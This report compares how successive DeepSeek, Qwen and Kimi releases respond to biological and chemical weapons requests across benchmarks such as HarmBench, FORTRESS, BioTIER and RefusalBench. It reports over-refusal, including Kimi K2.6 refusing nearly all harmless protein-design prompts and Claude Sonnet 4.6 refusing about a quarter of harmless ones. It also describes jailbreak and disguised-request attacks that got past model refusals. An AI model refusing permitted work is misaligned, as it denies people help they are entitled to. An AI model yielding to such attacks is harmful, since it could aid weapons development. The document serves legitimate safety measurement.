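# Changes in biological and chemical safety behavior across successive DeepSeek, Qwen and Kimi releases

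## Which releases are compared, and what is measured?

DeepSeek, Qwen and Kimi are families of large language models from China. The Hangzhou company DeepSeek makes the DeepSeek models, the technology group Alibaba makes Qwen, and the Beijing start-up Moonshot AI makes Kimi. All three publish the weights of most of their recent models. Weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and they determine how it answers. Anyone with enough hardware can download, run and alter an open-weight model.

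A model's biological and chemical safety behavior is how it responds to requests for help that could contribute to a weapon, such as a more dangerous pathogen or a toxic agent. The worry is that a capable chatbot could give a person with little laboratory training advice that used to require an expert. Soon after its release in January 2025, DeepSeek's R1 model drew criticism for answering such questions. The three developers have released many models since then. The newer ones may refuse more often, contain more knowledge that a weapon-maker could use, or both.

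### The releases

| Family | Release | Date | Open weights? |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | V3 | 26 December 2024 | Yes |
| DeepSeek | R1 | 20 January 2025 | Yes |
| DeepSeek | V3-0324 | 24 March 2025 | Yes |
| DeepSeek | R1-0528 | 28 May 2025 | Yes |
| DeepSeek | V3.1 | 21 August 2025 | Yes |
| DeepSeek | V3.2 | 1 December 2025 (experimental version 29 September) | Yes |
| DeepSeek | V4 (Pro and Flash) | 24 April 2026 (official versions 31 July and 13 August) | Yes |
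| DeepSeek | V4.1-Flash | 10 September 2026 (updated 17 October) | Yes |
| Qwen | 2.5 | 19 September 2024 | Yes |
| Qwen | 3 | 29 April 2025 | Yes |
| Qwen | 3-2507 | 21 July to 6 August 2025 | Yes |
| Qwen | 3-Next | 11 September 2025 | Yes |
| Qwen | 3-Max | September 2025 | No |
| Qwen | 3.5 | 16 February 2026 | Yes |
| Qwen | 3.7-Max | 20 May 2026 | No |
| Qwen | 3.8 | 12 August 2026 | Yes |
| Kimi | k1.5 | January 2025 | No |
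| Kimi | K2 | 11 July 2025 | Yes |
| Kimi | K2 Thinking | 6 November 2025 | Yes |
| Kimi | K2.5 | 27 January 2026 | Yes |
| Kimi | K2.6 | 20 April 2026 | Yes |
| Kimi | K3 | July 2026 (weights 27 July) | Yes |

The DeepSeek dates come from the company's *Change Log*, which records changes to its API (the interface through which other software sends requests to its models). In *A Technical Tour of the DeepSeek Models from V3 to V3.2*, Raschka describes the flagships of that period as open-weight. DeepSeek then released V4 on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, according to The Next Web's *DeepSeek returns with V4-Pro and V4-Flash, a year after its ‘Sputnik moment’*. DeepSeek has so far released V4.1 only in the Flash size.

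The release dates for the open Qwen models come from the Qwen team's release notes up to the July 2025 update, and from the Qwen page for the newer series after that. Alibaba (2025) presented Qwen3-Max at its annual cloud conference, and Alibaba (2026) announced Qwen3.7-Max the following May. Users could access both Max models only through Alibaba's cloud, according to The Decoder's *Alibaba's latest AI model ran autonomously for 35 hours*. Qwen3.8 was the first open release of a Max-class model.

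Moonshot's release dates come from more scattered sources. Willison (2025), a software developer who keeps a log of model releases, dates K2 to 11 July. Moonshot AI's *New Feature Release Log* gives the date of K2 Thinking, and the research firm SemiAnalysis takes the date of K2.5 from Moonshot's own channels. Cloudflare was hosting K2.6 on 20 April 2026 (*Moonshot AI Kimi K2.6 now available on Workers AI*, 2026). Moonshot first offered K3 as a hosted service and promised the weights by 27 July (*Kimi K3*, 2026). Willison (2026), in *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*, confirms that they arrived that day.

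Release names are less stable than the table suggests, because a developer can point the same API name at different models over time. From December 2024 to July 2026, DeepSeek used the API name "deepseek-chat" for V3, V3-0324, V3.1, a minor revision of V3.1, two versions of V3.2 and finally V4-Flash. A test report that gives only that name and no date could refer to any of them. In September 2026 DeepSeek retired V4-Flash and routed requests for it to V4.1-Flash, so an old test script written for V4-Flash now runs on the newer model. The Next Web's *DeepSeek launches V4.1-Flash and retires V4-Pro, its flagship model* reported that V4-Pro was being retired too, but DeepSeek's log records a decision to keep serving it. Alibaba handles naming better for at least some models. Alibaba Cloud's *Model Studio* lists a snapshot of Qwen3-Max with the date 23 September 2025 in its name, which a tester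 can cite exactly.

### Knowledge, refusals and filters

Successive releases can differ in the model's knowledge, the questions it refuses to answer, and the prompts or responses the provider blocks.

Most of a model's knowledge comes from the first and longest phase of training, in which it learns to predict text from an enormous collection that includes virology and chemistry. This knowledge is dual-use, meaning it serves both legitimate research and weapons work, and a developer can't easily remove the second use while keeping the first. Later phases of training shape how the model uses what it has learned. They include safety training, which teaches the model to decline harmful requests. A developer can strengthen or neglect safety training without changing the model's knowledge much.

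DeepSeek says its July 2026 revision of V4-Flash has the same architecture and size as the April preview, and that it redid only the later training. If the two versions refuse different shares of dangerous requests under the same conditions, the later training is the likely cause. The cause is harder to identify for most pairs of releases, because they differ in far more than their later training.

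Provider filters are software separate from the model. Qwen Cloud, Alibaba's service for developers, automatically screens every request and answer. When it blocks one, the customer's program receives an error code instead of a reply. Moonshot AI's *Error codes* describes a similar error for inputs or outputs that trigger the company's safety review. On 13 November 2026, DeepSeek added a safety check to its API that reviews inputs and outputs and returns a refusal marker when it finds a risk, but developers have to enable it. The same announcement lists safety among the components that already worked alongside the model in DeepSeek's own app. DeepSeek's log has no earlier entry for such an option in the API. Two people who tested the same DeepSeek model in 2025, one in the app and one through the API, may well have faced different safeguards.

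The filters' targets are also vague. Qwen Cloud describes them as "harmful, illegal, or inappropriate content", so it is unclear whether a technical question about growing a virus would trigger the filter.

Filters matter here because a download does not include them. Suppose a tester sends 100 dangerous requests to a hosted service and counts 80 refusals, 30 from the model and 50 from the filter. Someone who runs the downloaded weights should still get the 30 refusals, but no filter blocks the other 50 requests, and the model may refuse some, all or none of them. The refusal rate of the weights could be anywhere from 30 to 80 percent, and the hosted test can't narrow that range. Refusals that came from screening the output are the most likely to disappear, because the model had probably already written an answer.

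Anyone who downloads the model can also train it further, which can weaken the refusals it learned in safety training, whether or not they intend this. This is common. Alibaba counted about 170,000 models derived from its Qwen and Wan series by September 2025 (Wan generates images and video). In March 2026, the coding company Cursor launched a model it had built by doing extensive further training on Kimi K2.5, according to a Moonshot statement reproduced by Willison. The refusal rate of K2.5 can't be used to predict that of Cursor's model.

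Companies other than the developer also host some of these models. Cloudflare serves K2.6, and Google Cloud offers DeepSeek's models both as a managed service and for customers to deploy themselves (*DeepSeek models*). A refusal on one of these services reflects the model and anything the host has added, but not the original developer's filter. Outsiders can't remove Alibaba's filter from the two closed Max models, so they can measure only the model and filter together, unless they count the filter's error codes separately from the model's own refusals.

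### The tests

Two of the tests measure hazardous knowledge. The Center for AI Safety, the data company Scale AI and academic partners released the first, the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP), in 2024. It has 3,668 multiple-choice questions, of which 1,273 concern biology, 408 chemistry and the rest cybersecurity. It is called a proxy because it leaves out the most sensitive information and covers closely related knowledge instead. A model's hazardous-knowledge score is its accuracy, and because each question has four options, guessing yields about 25 percent. A high score shows that a model can answer questions about the relevant science, but not that it could guide somebody through an experiment that keeps failing.

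The Virology Capabilities Test (2025), from the biosecurity group SecureBio, the Center for AI Safety and others, measures that practical skill. Its 322 questions describe problems that arise in a virology laboratory and ask what went wrong or what to do next. Virologists wrote them so that a web search would not provide the answer. The test-taker has to judge every statement in a list correctly to get any credit. Expert virologists with internet access averaged about 22 percent on questions in their own specialities. Many questions include an image, which makes it harder to compare releases. The first entry in DeepSeek's log for a model that accepts images dates from August 2026, so earlier DeepSeek models could take only the text questions.

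Refusal sets instead measure whether a model declines dangerous requests. SOSBench (2025) contains 3,000 such requests across six scientific fields, with 500 each in biology and chemistry. The requests are based on hazards that appear in laws and regulations, and a language model grades the answers. SciKnowEval is mostly an ordinary science exam, but one part consists of harmful biology and chemistry questions that a model should refuse.

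HarmBench (2024) covers 510 harmful behaviors, and one of its categories groups chemical and biological weapons with illegal drugs. That category has only a few dozen text requests, and a model can earn credit there for refusing to discuss drug synthesis, which doesn't test how it responds to questions about pathogens. HarmBench was also designed for comparing attacks on safeguards, so some testers send its requests plainly and others disguise them. Results from the two methods should not be combined in one series.

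### Refusal rate, over-refusal and Youden's J

The refusal rate is the share of test requests that a model declines to answer in substance. An answer that opens with a warning and then supplies what the user asked for is not a refusal. Some papers use "compliance" for a correct refusal, while others use it for giving the harmful answer. The refusal rate does not measure the quality of answers, so a model that attempts a dangerous question and gets it badly wrong has not refused, even though its answer may be useless. Conversely, multiple-choice tests usually count a refusal as a wrong answer, which makes the model look less knowledgeable than it is.

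Over-refusal means declining a harmless request, such as a student's question about how vaccines work. It matters because a developer can push the refusal rate to 100 percent with a model that refuses everything. Youden's J, which the statistician William Youden proposed in 1950 for judging medical tests, corrects for this:

J = refusal rate on dangerous requests − refusal rate on harmless requests

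A hypothetical model that refuses 95 of 100 dangerous requests and 90 of 100 harmless ones barely distinguishes between the two. Its 95 percent refusal rate on dangerous requests looks excellent, but J = 0.95 − 0.90 = 0.05. J is 1 for a perfect model and 0 for a model that refuses everything or answers everything.

J also has a limitation, because it gives both kinds of error the same weight. A model that refuses 60 percent of dangerous requests and no harmless ones has J = 0.6, and so does a model that refuses every dangerous request and 40 percent of harmless ones. Someone worried about weapons would much prefer the second model, while most working biologists would prefer the first. J is therefore more useful when reported with both refusal rates.

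Concordia AI, a Beijing AI safety organisation, combines capability and safety in its Risk Index. The index rises with a model's dangerous capability and falls with its safety score. A new release that refuses more can therefore still have a higher index than its predecessor if it is also more capable.

### What a fair comparison needs

A comparison of two releases should use the same prompts and the same grader. Graders differ a good deal on partial answers, so switching to a stricter one can produce an apparent improvement with no change in the model. The access route should also be the same, for the reasons above. Where the weights are open, running both releases on the tester's own machines is the cleanest choice. It also keeps the test repeatable if a developer withdraws a model from its API. Moonshot AI removed K2.5 from its API on 31 August 2026, so nobody can now repeat a test of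 it there.

Reasoning settings are easier to overlook. Many of these models can write out a chain of reasoning before they answer, which may affect whether they refuse. The original Qwen3 does this by default and lets the user switch it off. In the July 2025 update, Qwen split the two modes into separate models, so comparing Qwen3 on its default setting with the new Instruct model changes the mode as well as the release. DeepSeek and Moonshot have since added adjustable levels of reasoning effort, which a tester would also need to hold fixed.

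Sampling noise also affects comparisons between releases. Suppose an older release refuses 20 of 50 dangerous requests and a newer one refuses 30 of 50, a rise from 40 to 60 percent. If the two tests used different samples of prompts, the margin of error on that 20-point difference is about 19 percentage points either way. With 500 prompts per release, it shrinks to about 6 points.

Using identical prompts helps because the tester can then look only at the prompts where the releases disagree. If the newer release refuses 15 prompts that the older one answered and answers 5 that the older one refused, chance alone would produce a split at least that uneven about 4 percent of the time. If the figures are instead 25 and 15, each release's refusal rate is the same as in the first case, but chance would produce a split at least that uneven about 15 percent of the time. In a small test, a reader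 can't tell from the two refusal rates alone which case applies.

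## How did the early-2025 releases handle biological and chemical requests?

DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot AI have all replaced their early-2025 models several times, so tests of those models don't describe how current ones behave, but they do provide a baseline for judging later releases. Several groups tested R1 with different methods and usually found it the most willing to help, or close to it, so that finding is fairly firm. How often it helped is much less certain, because the groups counted different things. There is little evidence on Qwen2.5 and practically none on Kimi k1.5.

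### The first criticisms of R1

Two companies published test results critical of R1 on 31 January 2025, eleven days after its release, and the head of a rival developer also criticized the model on 5 February.

Schneider (2025), in *ChinaTalk*, asked Dario Amodei, chief executive of DeepSeek's US rival Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, whether he had anything to say to DeepSeek. Amodei replied that Anthropic tests whether models can produce information about biological weapons that is not on Google or easy to find in textbooks. He said the DeepSeek model had done worse than basically any other Anthropic had tested because it had "absolutely no blocks whatsoever" against producing such information. He also said he did not think current models were literally dangerous in this way, though they might be later that year or the next.

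This statement is hard to use as a baseline. Amodei gave no figures, did not name the version, and did not say whether Anthropic had run the downloaded weights or used DeepSeek's hosted service. The version matters because V3 and R1 came out less than a month apart and behaved very differently in at least one later test. His complaint was also about missing refusals, which are not a measure of the model's knowledge. Anthropic competes with DeepSeek, and Amodei spent much of the interview arguing for tighter controls on chip exports to China. The statement could still be true, and his remark that the models were not yet dangerous did little to support that argument. But nobody outside Anthropic can check the result or repeat the test on a newer release.

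Researchers at the networking company Cisco and the University of Pennsylvania drew 50 requests at random from HarmBench and used a program to search for ways past R1's refusals. They set the model's temperature, which controls how random its answers are, to zero so that the results would be repeatable, and people helped check the successes. R1 answered all 50 requests.

That result shows that a program could overcome R1's refusals, but not that R1 would answer any dangerous request a user typed in plainly. Some other models were nearly as vulnerable as R1. The same attack succeeded on 96 percent of requests to Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, according to TechRadar's *DeepSeek ‘incredibly vulnerable’ to attacks, research claims*, and on 86 percent of requests to OpenAI's GPT-4o. In a sample of 50, the difference between R1 and Llama is two requests, which could easily be chance. The gap between R1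 and the most resistant models is too large to be chance. Capacity Media's *DeepSeek failed all safety tests, responding to harmful prompts, Cisco data reveals* gives success rates of 26 percent for OpenAI's o1 and 36 percent for Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

In Cisco's test, Llama 3.1 405B and GPT-4o did as badly as R1 on chemical and biological requests. In a later study, 28 of 200 HarmBench requests belonged to this category. At that rate, Cisco's 50 requests would have included only about seven, and some of those may have concerned illegal drugs rather than weapons. The test is therefore decent evidence that R1's safeguards were weak in general, but almost no evidence that R1 was worse than Llama or GPT-4o on weapons.

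Cisco suggested that DeepSeek's cheap training methods might have compromised the model's safety. Its test could not establish this because it did not include V3 or any other model that would isolate the effect of those methods. Cisco also sells a product for testing and protecting AI systems, which uses a method similar to the test's.

Press coverage made the two criticisms harder to tell apart. Fortune (2025) reported that R1 had supplied recipes for "chemical concoctions" in the Cisco test, but not how other models did on such requests. All Global News' *Anthropic CEO Criticizes DeepSeek's Bioweapons Data Safety Test Performance*, which rewrites a TechCrunch report, put Cisco's 100 percent figure right after Amodei's remarks. The article notes that Cisco's findings were not about bioweapons, but some readers still quoted Cisco's percentages as Anthropic's bioweapons results. Anthropic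 has published no percentages for its bioweapons test, and neither it nor DeepSeek answered TechCrunch's request for comment.

The other criticism of 31 January came from Enkrypt AI, a Boston company that sells AI security. Its *Red Teaming Report* (2025) gives R1 a "HIGH" risk rating for what it calls CBRN content (CBRN normally stands for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear). R1 produced such content in 13 percent of attacks, 3.5 times the rate for o1 and Claude 3 Opus and twice the rate for GPT-4o. This implies rates of about 4 percent for o1 and Claude 3 Opus and 6 or 7 percent for GPT-4o.

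Those ratios are the earliest published comparison of R1 with US models on roughly this subject, but they are weak evidence. The report describes the test as covering chemistry, biology and cybersecurity, so some of the 13 percent may have nothing to do with weapons of mass destruction. The test looked for "graduate level" content, which could include ordinary science teaching. Enkrypt AI did not say how many requests it sent, so nobody can calculate a margin of error. The company's press release, Enkrypt AI (2025), led with a more dramatic figure, that R1 was 11 times as likely as o1 to produce harmful output, but this came from a separate test of content such as hate speech and criminal planning. The company also sells the kind of safeguards the report recommends.

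### R1 against V3 and other models

Two studies from the following months give a better baseline. *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (2025), a broad study of how R1 reasons, includes a test using HarmBench requests with no attempt to get past refusals. The researchers sent 200 requests to R1, V3 and two small US models, Google's Gemma-2-9B and Meta's Llama-3.1-8B. In the chemical and biological category, Llama Guard, Meta's classifier for unsafe text, flagged 46.4 percent of R1's answers as harmful, compared with 3.6 percent each for V3 and Gemma and 7.1 percent for Llama.

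These percentages correspond to 13, 1, 1 and 2 harmful answers out of 28. Even with so few requests, the difference between R1 and V3 is unlikely to be due to chance. All the models received the same requests, and a split at least this uneven would occur by chance less than 0.2 percent of the time, whether or not R1 also gave a harmful answer to the one request that V3 did.

DeepSeek made R1 by further training the base version of V3, so the two models should have similar knowledge of biology and chemistry, and the later training is the likely reason they behaved so differently. *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* raises two possible explanations but can't distinguish between them. Learning to reason at length before answering might have weakened R1's refusals, or DeepSeek might have done less safety training on R1.

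If Anthropic tested R1, the earlier claim of "absolutely no blocks" can't be true of dangerous requests in general, because R1 gave no harmful answer to 15 of these 28. It could still be true of Anthropic's own questions, which may have been more technical and less openly malicious. In a later version of *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), DeepSeek concedes that R1 did much worse than other models on HarmBench and attributes this to questions about intellectual property, but that can't explain the 13 harmful answers about weapons and drugs.

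When the same researchers disguised the requests, the differences between models nearly disappeared. Across all categories, the share of harmful answers rose from 30 to 72.5 percent for R1 and from 0.5 to 73 percent for Gemma. A test that relies on a strong attack, as Cisco's did, can therefore make a model that reliably refuses undisguised harmful requests look much like one that doesn't.

*FORTRESS* (Knight, Deshpande and colleagues, 2025), from Scale AI, is the largest early test that included R1. It tested 26 models on 500 disguised requests, 180 of which concerned chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or explosive weapons. Each request has its own list of four to seven yes-or-no questions about the answer, such as whether it names specific ingredients. Three language models vote on each question, and the risk score is the average percentage of questions that get a "yes". The score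 therefore measures how much harmful detail a model supplies, not how often it fails to refuse. On the weapons requests, the votes matched human judgments about 88 percent of the time.

Every disguised request also has a harmless counterpart on the same subject, which gives an over-refusal rate. The results for the 180 weapons requests and their counterparts include:

| Model | Risk score (0–100) | Over-refusal (%) |
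|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 77.2 | 0.0 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 61.8 | 1.1 |
| GPT-4o | 51.8 | 1.7 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 23.3 | 4.4 |
| o1 | 18.7 | 7.8 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 11.0 | 27.8 |

R1 had the highest risk score of all 26 models. It also refused none of the 180 harmless requests, whereas Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused 50 of them. (The paper's abstract gives R1's over-refusal rate across all subjects as 0.06 percent. The tables have 0.60 percent, or 3 requests in 500, which must be the correct figure, since 0.06 percent would be less than one request.)

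Llama 3.1 405B is the most interesting comparison because its weights are public, like R1's, but its risk score was less than a third of R1's, with only modest over-refusal. So open weights alone don't explain R1's result. Cisco's attack, however, succeeded against Llama 96 percent of the time. This contrast is probably due in large part to the test methods, since Cisco's program could keep searching until it found something that worked, while FORTRESS sends each model one fixed message. Fixed messages are more useful for comparing releases because a safer release can get a better score.

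FORTRESS developed its requests on other models, mostly from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, rather than selecting the ones that worked on R1. That should have made the test harder for those companies' models than for R1, but R1 still did worst. A more serious limitation is that only 37 of the requests concern chemical weapons and 30 concern biological ones, so explosives and nuclear material account for most of the score in the table. Knight and colleagues also acknowledge that the writers of the requests and questions lacked deep expertise in the subjects. A high score therefore means that an answer looks specific and usable, but not that it would work.

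In September 2026, R1 still had the worst overall risk score, 74.4, of more than 50 models on Scale AI's *Fortress* leaderboard. The leaderboard adds private requests, which developers can't have trained on, bringing the total to about 1,010.

A later DeepSeek release could look better or worse depending on which of these results is the baseline. R1 helped with 13 percent of requests in one test, 46 percent in another and 100 percent in a third, and no adjustment makes those figures comparable. The comparison also depends on the starting release. R1 gave 13 harmful answers to 28 requests, so a successor could easily improve on it, but V3 gave only one, which leaves almost no room for improvement on those requests.

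### Qwen2.5 and Kimi k1.5

Almost all the criticism in early 2025 was directed at DeepSeek. Cisco's comparison of six models included no Qwen or Kimi models, and Enkrypt AI compared R1 only with models from OpenAI and Anthropic. *Safety Evaluation of DeepSeek Models in Chinese Contexts* (2025) lists further tests of R1 by the security company Adversa AI and by Chatterbox Labs, which measures AI risk, and then reports its own tests of R1 and V3 in Chinese. R1 attracted this scrutiny because it was suddenly famous, so the lack of similar reports about Qwen2.5 is not evidence that Qwen2.5 was safer.

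The available figures are mixed. In FORTRESS, Qwen2.5-72B did better than R1 and worse than GPT-4o. It tied with Mistral's open-weight Mixtral 8x22B on the weapons requests. Qwen2.5-72B also refused very few harmless requests.

*The Safety Gap Toolkit* (2025) reports more favorable results. It measured how often open-weight models respond to dangerous requests about biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. Qwen2.5-72B, as Alibaba released it, answered about a fifth of the requests in each subject. The 32-billion-parameter version answered about the same share, but the 7-billion version answered roughly two-fifths of the biology and chemistry requests. It also scored lower on the WMDP biology questions, which test hazardous knowledge, with 75 percent against 84 percent for the 72-billion version. A comparison of Qwen2.5 with a later Qwen generation therefore has to match model sizes, or an effect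 of size may look like a change in safety training.

Qwen2.5 did far worse on a third test. Shanghai AI Laboratory's *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) reports that Qwen2.5-72B refused only 1.3 percent of the harmful chemical questions in SciKnowEval, and DeepSeek-V3 only 3.3 percent. Yet the same Qwen model refused about four-fifths of dangerous requests in another study, and V3 gave only one harmful answer to the 28 plain chemical and biological requests from HarmBench.

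The results may differ partly because the tests measure different things. A grader looking for harmful content may not flag a vague or mistaken answer, even though the model has not refused. The choice of questions probably matters more, since a model can learn to decline obvious requests for a weapon and still answer a technical question about a dangerous substance. Because the results differ, neither Qwen2.5 nor V3 has a single early-2025 refusal rate to compare with later releases.

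Testers can still fill these gaps for Qwen2.5, V3 and R1, whose weights are public. They can run these models today with the same requests and grader as their successors. Outsiders can't run Kimi k1.5 on their own machines, because Moonshot AI offered it only as a hosted service, and it appears in neither FORTRESS nor the Cisco and Enkrypt AI comparisons. Repeatable tests across Kimi releases therefore have to start with K2, which came out in July 2025, six months after R1 and well after the criticism of DeepSeek had become public.

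## Do later releases refuse more when all get the same biological prompts?

Two benchmarks from 2026, BioTIER and RefusalBench, each gave the same biological requests to several DeepSeek, Qwen and Kimi releases, but their results differ. In BioTIER, the oldest release tested in each family refused the fewest dangerous requests, though all seven releases answered most of them. In RefusalBench, DeepSeek's V3.2 refused fewer plainly harmful requests than the older R1. Kimi K2.6 refused nearly everything there, harmless or not, which is hard to reconcile with its answering most of the dangerous requests in BioTIER.

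BioTIER and RefusalBench cover biology, not chemistry, so they cannot show whether the three developers' models now refuse more requests about chemical weapons. RefusalBench covers only protein design. The biosecurity group SecureBio, which built BioTIER, plans to add chemistry and other subjects, according to its paper *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER*.

### How BioTIER works

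*BioTIER* (Marshall, Medeiros and colleagues, 2026) tested 52 models on 542 prompts. Fifteen specialists with doctorates wrote the prompts by hand, and each prompt needed consensus approval over three rounds of review.

A model should refuse 398 of the prompts when it doesn't know who is asking. Of these, 249 concern the highest-risk subjects, such as obtaining dangerous pathogens or evading the checks that companies run on orders for synthetic DNA. The other 149 concern dual-use research, such as general methods of engineering viruses, and under the paper's criteria verified scientists could get answers to them. Some prompts are blunt and others are set in a research scenario, so a model can't do well just by reacting to alarming words.

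The remaining 144 prompts are harmless, and a model should answer them. They range from ordinary cell biology to safe aspects of dangerous subjects, such as the diplomatic history of biological weapons.

Each model received every prompt ten times, as a single message with no tools or worked examples. Three small models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic voted on whether each reply contained the specific information requested. A reply that offered only general or related information counted as a refusal. The three graders agreed about 96 percent of the time.

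The testers also counted a block by a provider's filter as a refusal. When a reply was empty, they graded the model's written reasoning if they could recover it, and recorded a refusal only if there was no reasoning either.

### BioTIER results by family

DeepSeek-V3.1 refused 5.6 percent of the dangerous prompts on average, the lowest rate of all 52 models. Marshall and colleagues give only ranges for the other six releases in their text, but each release's refusals can be calculated from one of their supplementary tables. The table covers 12 dangerous prompts on a single subject, which they do not name for safety reasons. All seven releases answered all 12, and the table lists what share of each model's answered prompts these 12 make up. For V3.1 the share is 3.17 percent, so it answered 12 / 0.0317 ≈ 379 of the 398 prompts and refused 19. The paper also states the 379 figure directly.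 The same calculation works for the other releases.

A prompt counts as refused here only if the model declined it in at least seven of the ten runs:

| Family | Release | Released | Tested in 2026 | Dangerous prompts refused (of 398) | Average refusal rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | V3.1 | 21 August 2025 | 12 May | 19 (4.8%) | 5.6% |
| DeepSeek | V4 Pro | 24 April 2026 | 10 June | 76 (19.1%) | under 30% |
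| Qwen | Qwen3-235B Thinking | April or July 2025 | 6 April | 61 (15.3%) | under 30% |
| Qwen | Qwen3.5-397B | 16 February 2026 | 7 April | 106 (26.6%) | 30–50% |
| Qwen | Qwen3.7-Max | 20 May 2026 | 2 June | 101 (25.4%) | 30–50% |
| Kimi | K2.5 | 27 January 2026 | 12 May | 55 (13.8%) | under 30% |
| Kimi | K2.6 | 20 April 2026 | 8 June | 74 (18.6%) | under 30% |

(Marshall and colleagues don't say whether their Qwen3-235B was the original April 2025 model or the July update.)

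The counts are slightly lower than the averages because a prompt that a model refuses in five runs out of ten raises its average but not its count. This is why Qwen3.5 can average above 30 percent with a count of 26.6 percent. Both Qwen averages are probably near the bottom of their range, since GLM 5.2, from the Chinese developer Z.ai, refused more prompts than either Qwen model (114) and averaged 33.4 percent.

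DeepSeek's increase is the largest, at 57 prompts from V3.1 to V4 Pro. The counts don't show which prompts each release refused, but even if the two sets of refusals overlapped as little as possible, a gap this large would almost never arise by chance. The same is true of the increase from Qwen3 to Qwen3.5.

The evidence of a change is less clear for Kimi, where K2.5 refused 55 prompts and K2.6 refused 74. Both refused the 10 prompts that all 52 models refused. If they share no other refusals, K2.6 refused 64 prompts that K2.5 answered, and K2.5 refused 45 that K2.6 answered. A split at least that uneven would occur by chance about 8 percent of the time. If K2.6 instead refused everything K2.5 did and 19 prompts more, the result would practically never occur by chance. The actual overlap is probably closer to the second case, since Marshall and colleagues found that stricter models tend to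 refuse nearly all the prompts that more lenient ones refuse. Qwen3.7-Max refused five fewer prompts than Qwen3.5, which is too small a difference to count as a change.

The newer releases did not refuse more harmless prompts. Most of the 52 models answered more than 98 percent of them. Of the seven releases, only K2.5 was clearly below that, at between 95.3 and 97.8 percent, and K2.6 did better. Kimi therefore improved on both dangerous and harmless prompts between January and April 2026. Because these models refused almost no harmless prompts, Youden's J is nearly the same as their refusal rate on dangerous prompts. For V3.1, J can't be higher than 0.056.

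### Why the scores rose

More safety training could account for these increases, but BioTIER can't establish it, because other things changed along with the release.

Differences in reasoning make the releases harder to compare. Marshall and colleagues ran each model at its highest available reasoning setting. They ran V4 Pro at maximum effort but list no reasoning level for V3.1. They caution that their DeepSeek series mixes a general model with a reasoning one, and that the Qwen releases differ in size, product line or reasoning mode. SecureBio says it runs the evaluations on its public dashboard, including BioTIER, with identical configurations, but "highest available" still means a different amount of reasoning for different models. It isn't obvious whether these differences raise or lower refusal rates. R1 reasons at length, and it gave far more harmful answers than V3 in the HarmBench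 comparison from early 2025.

The testers may also have reached the two DeepSeek models by different routes. DeepSeek had replaced V3.1 on its own API months before the test in May 2026, so they presumably used another host for it, whereas V4 Pro was available from DeepSeek itself. DeepSeek's log lists no safety filter in its API until November 2026, so a filter is unlikely to explain V4 Pro's higher score. A filter is more likely to have affected Qwen3.7-Max's score. Marshall and colleagues group that model with the open-weight ones, but it is closed, so some of its 101 refusals may have come from Alibaba's filter, and the model itself may refuse less than Qwen3.5 does.

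Scores on hosted services can also change without a new release. In July 2026, the testers repeated BioTIER on four leading closed models, five to eight weeks after the original runs. Refusals rose by 28 percentage points for Gemini 3.1 Pro, fell by 15 for GPT-5.5 and by 12 for Grok 4.20, and stayed level for Claude Opus 4.8. The share of Gemini's refusals that came from the API rose from none to nearly all, which suggests a new filter. The testers did not retest any DeepSeek, Qwen or Kimi model. Downloaded weights don't change, but a host's filter can, and shifts of this size are larger than Kimi's whole increase.

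### How large the improvement is

Other developers' scores have risen much further. Google's models went from roughly 9–12 percent in the Gemini 2.5 series to about 45–54 percent in the Gemini 3 series, before the July change. OpenAI's went from 11–26 percent in the GPT-4 series to 47–73 percent in the GPT-5 series. Open weights don't fully explain the gap, because OpenAI's open-weight GPT-oss 120B refused 47.1 percent of the prompts. Very low scores are not limited to Chinese developers either, since models from the French company Mistral refused only 9 or 10 percent.

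The strictest model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, refused 96.4 percent of the dangerous prompts but also about 24 percent of the harmless ones. None of the seven Chinese releases is close to that level of over-refusal, so they could refuse a good deal more before it became a serious problem.

Many of the 149 dual-use prompts are arguably legitimate research questions that a model does nothing wrong by answering, but all seven releases also answered more than half of the other 249, which the testers consider most dangerous. This is true even if every refusal fell in that highest-risk group. V3.1 refused only 19 of the 398 prompts, so it answered at least 230 of the 249. The same calculation gives at least 173 answered for V4 Pro, 175 for K2.6 and 143 for Qwen3.5, the strictest of the seven.

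A prompt counts as "answered" if the model answered it in at least four of the ten runs, so some of these prompts would need a second or third try. The graders did not check whether the answers were correct. Marshall and colleagues therefore treat the results as an upper limit on the information a user could get, not as a measure of how much the answers would help someone build a weapon.

The older weights are also still available. V3.1 alone answered 379 of the 398 prompts, and a user with access to all 52 models could have got answers to only nine more. If V4 Pro refuses a prompt, the user can go back to V3.1, although it may give a weaker answer.

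### How RefusalBench works

RefusalBench starts from a different worry, which is that a model's refusal can halt an automated research job partway through. Weidener, Brkić and colleagues (2026), in *RefusalBench*, all from the company Applied Scientific Intelligence, tested 19 models in May 2026. They wrote 141 main prompts in 47 groups of three. Within a group, each prompt sets the same protein-design task and only the target changes:

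- in the benign version, a human protein with no known security concern;
- in the borderline version, a protein from a pathogen that needs high containment or is on the World Health Organization's priority list;
- in the dual-use version, a protein from one of the most tightly controlled organisms, or a toxin.

The task is the same in both versions, so a model that refuses the dual-use version and answers the benign one must be reacting to the target.

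Fifteen further prompts act as a control. They ask for practical help with making something more harmful and don't mention defense, diagnosis or treatment. The authors withhold the text and say a well-designed model should refuse at least 95 percent of the time.

Each model got each prompt five times. Every run included a short system prompt (a standing instruction that precedes the user's message) telling the model to act as a computational biology assistant and answer as completely as possible. Three other language models classified the replies to the main prompts. For the 15 control prompts, a simple program searched the first 600 characters of each reply for refusal phrases.

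| Release | Benign refused | Borderline refused | Dual-use refused | Plainly harmful refused | J, dual-use | J, plainly harmful |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1 | 0.4% | 0.4% | 0.0% | 11 of 75 (14.7%) | −0.004 | 0.14 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 0.0% | 0.4% | 1.3% | 1 of 75 (1.3%) | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Qwen3-Next 80B | 2.6% | 2.6% | 8.9% | 36 of 75 (48.0%) | 0.06 | 0.45 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 91.5% | 97.0% | 95.3% | 75 of 75 (100%) | 0.04 | 0.09 |

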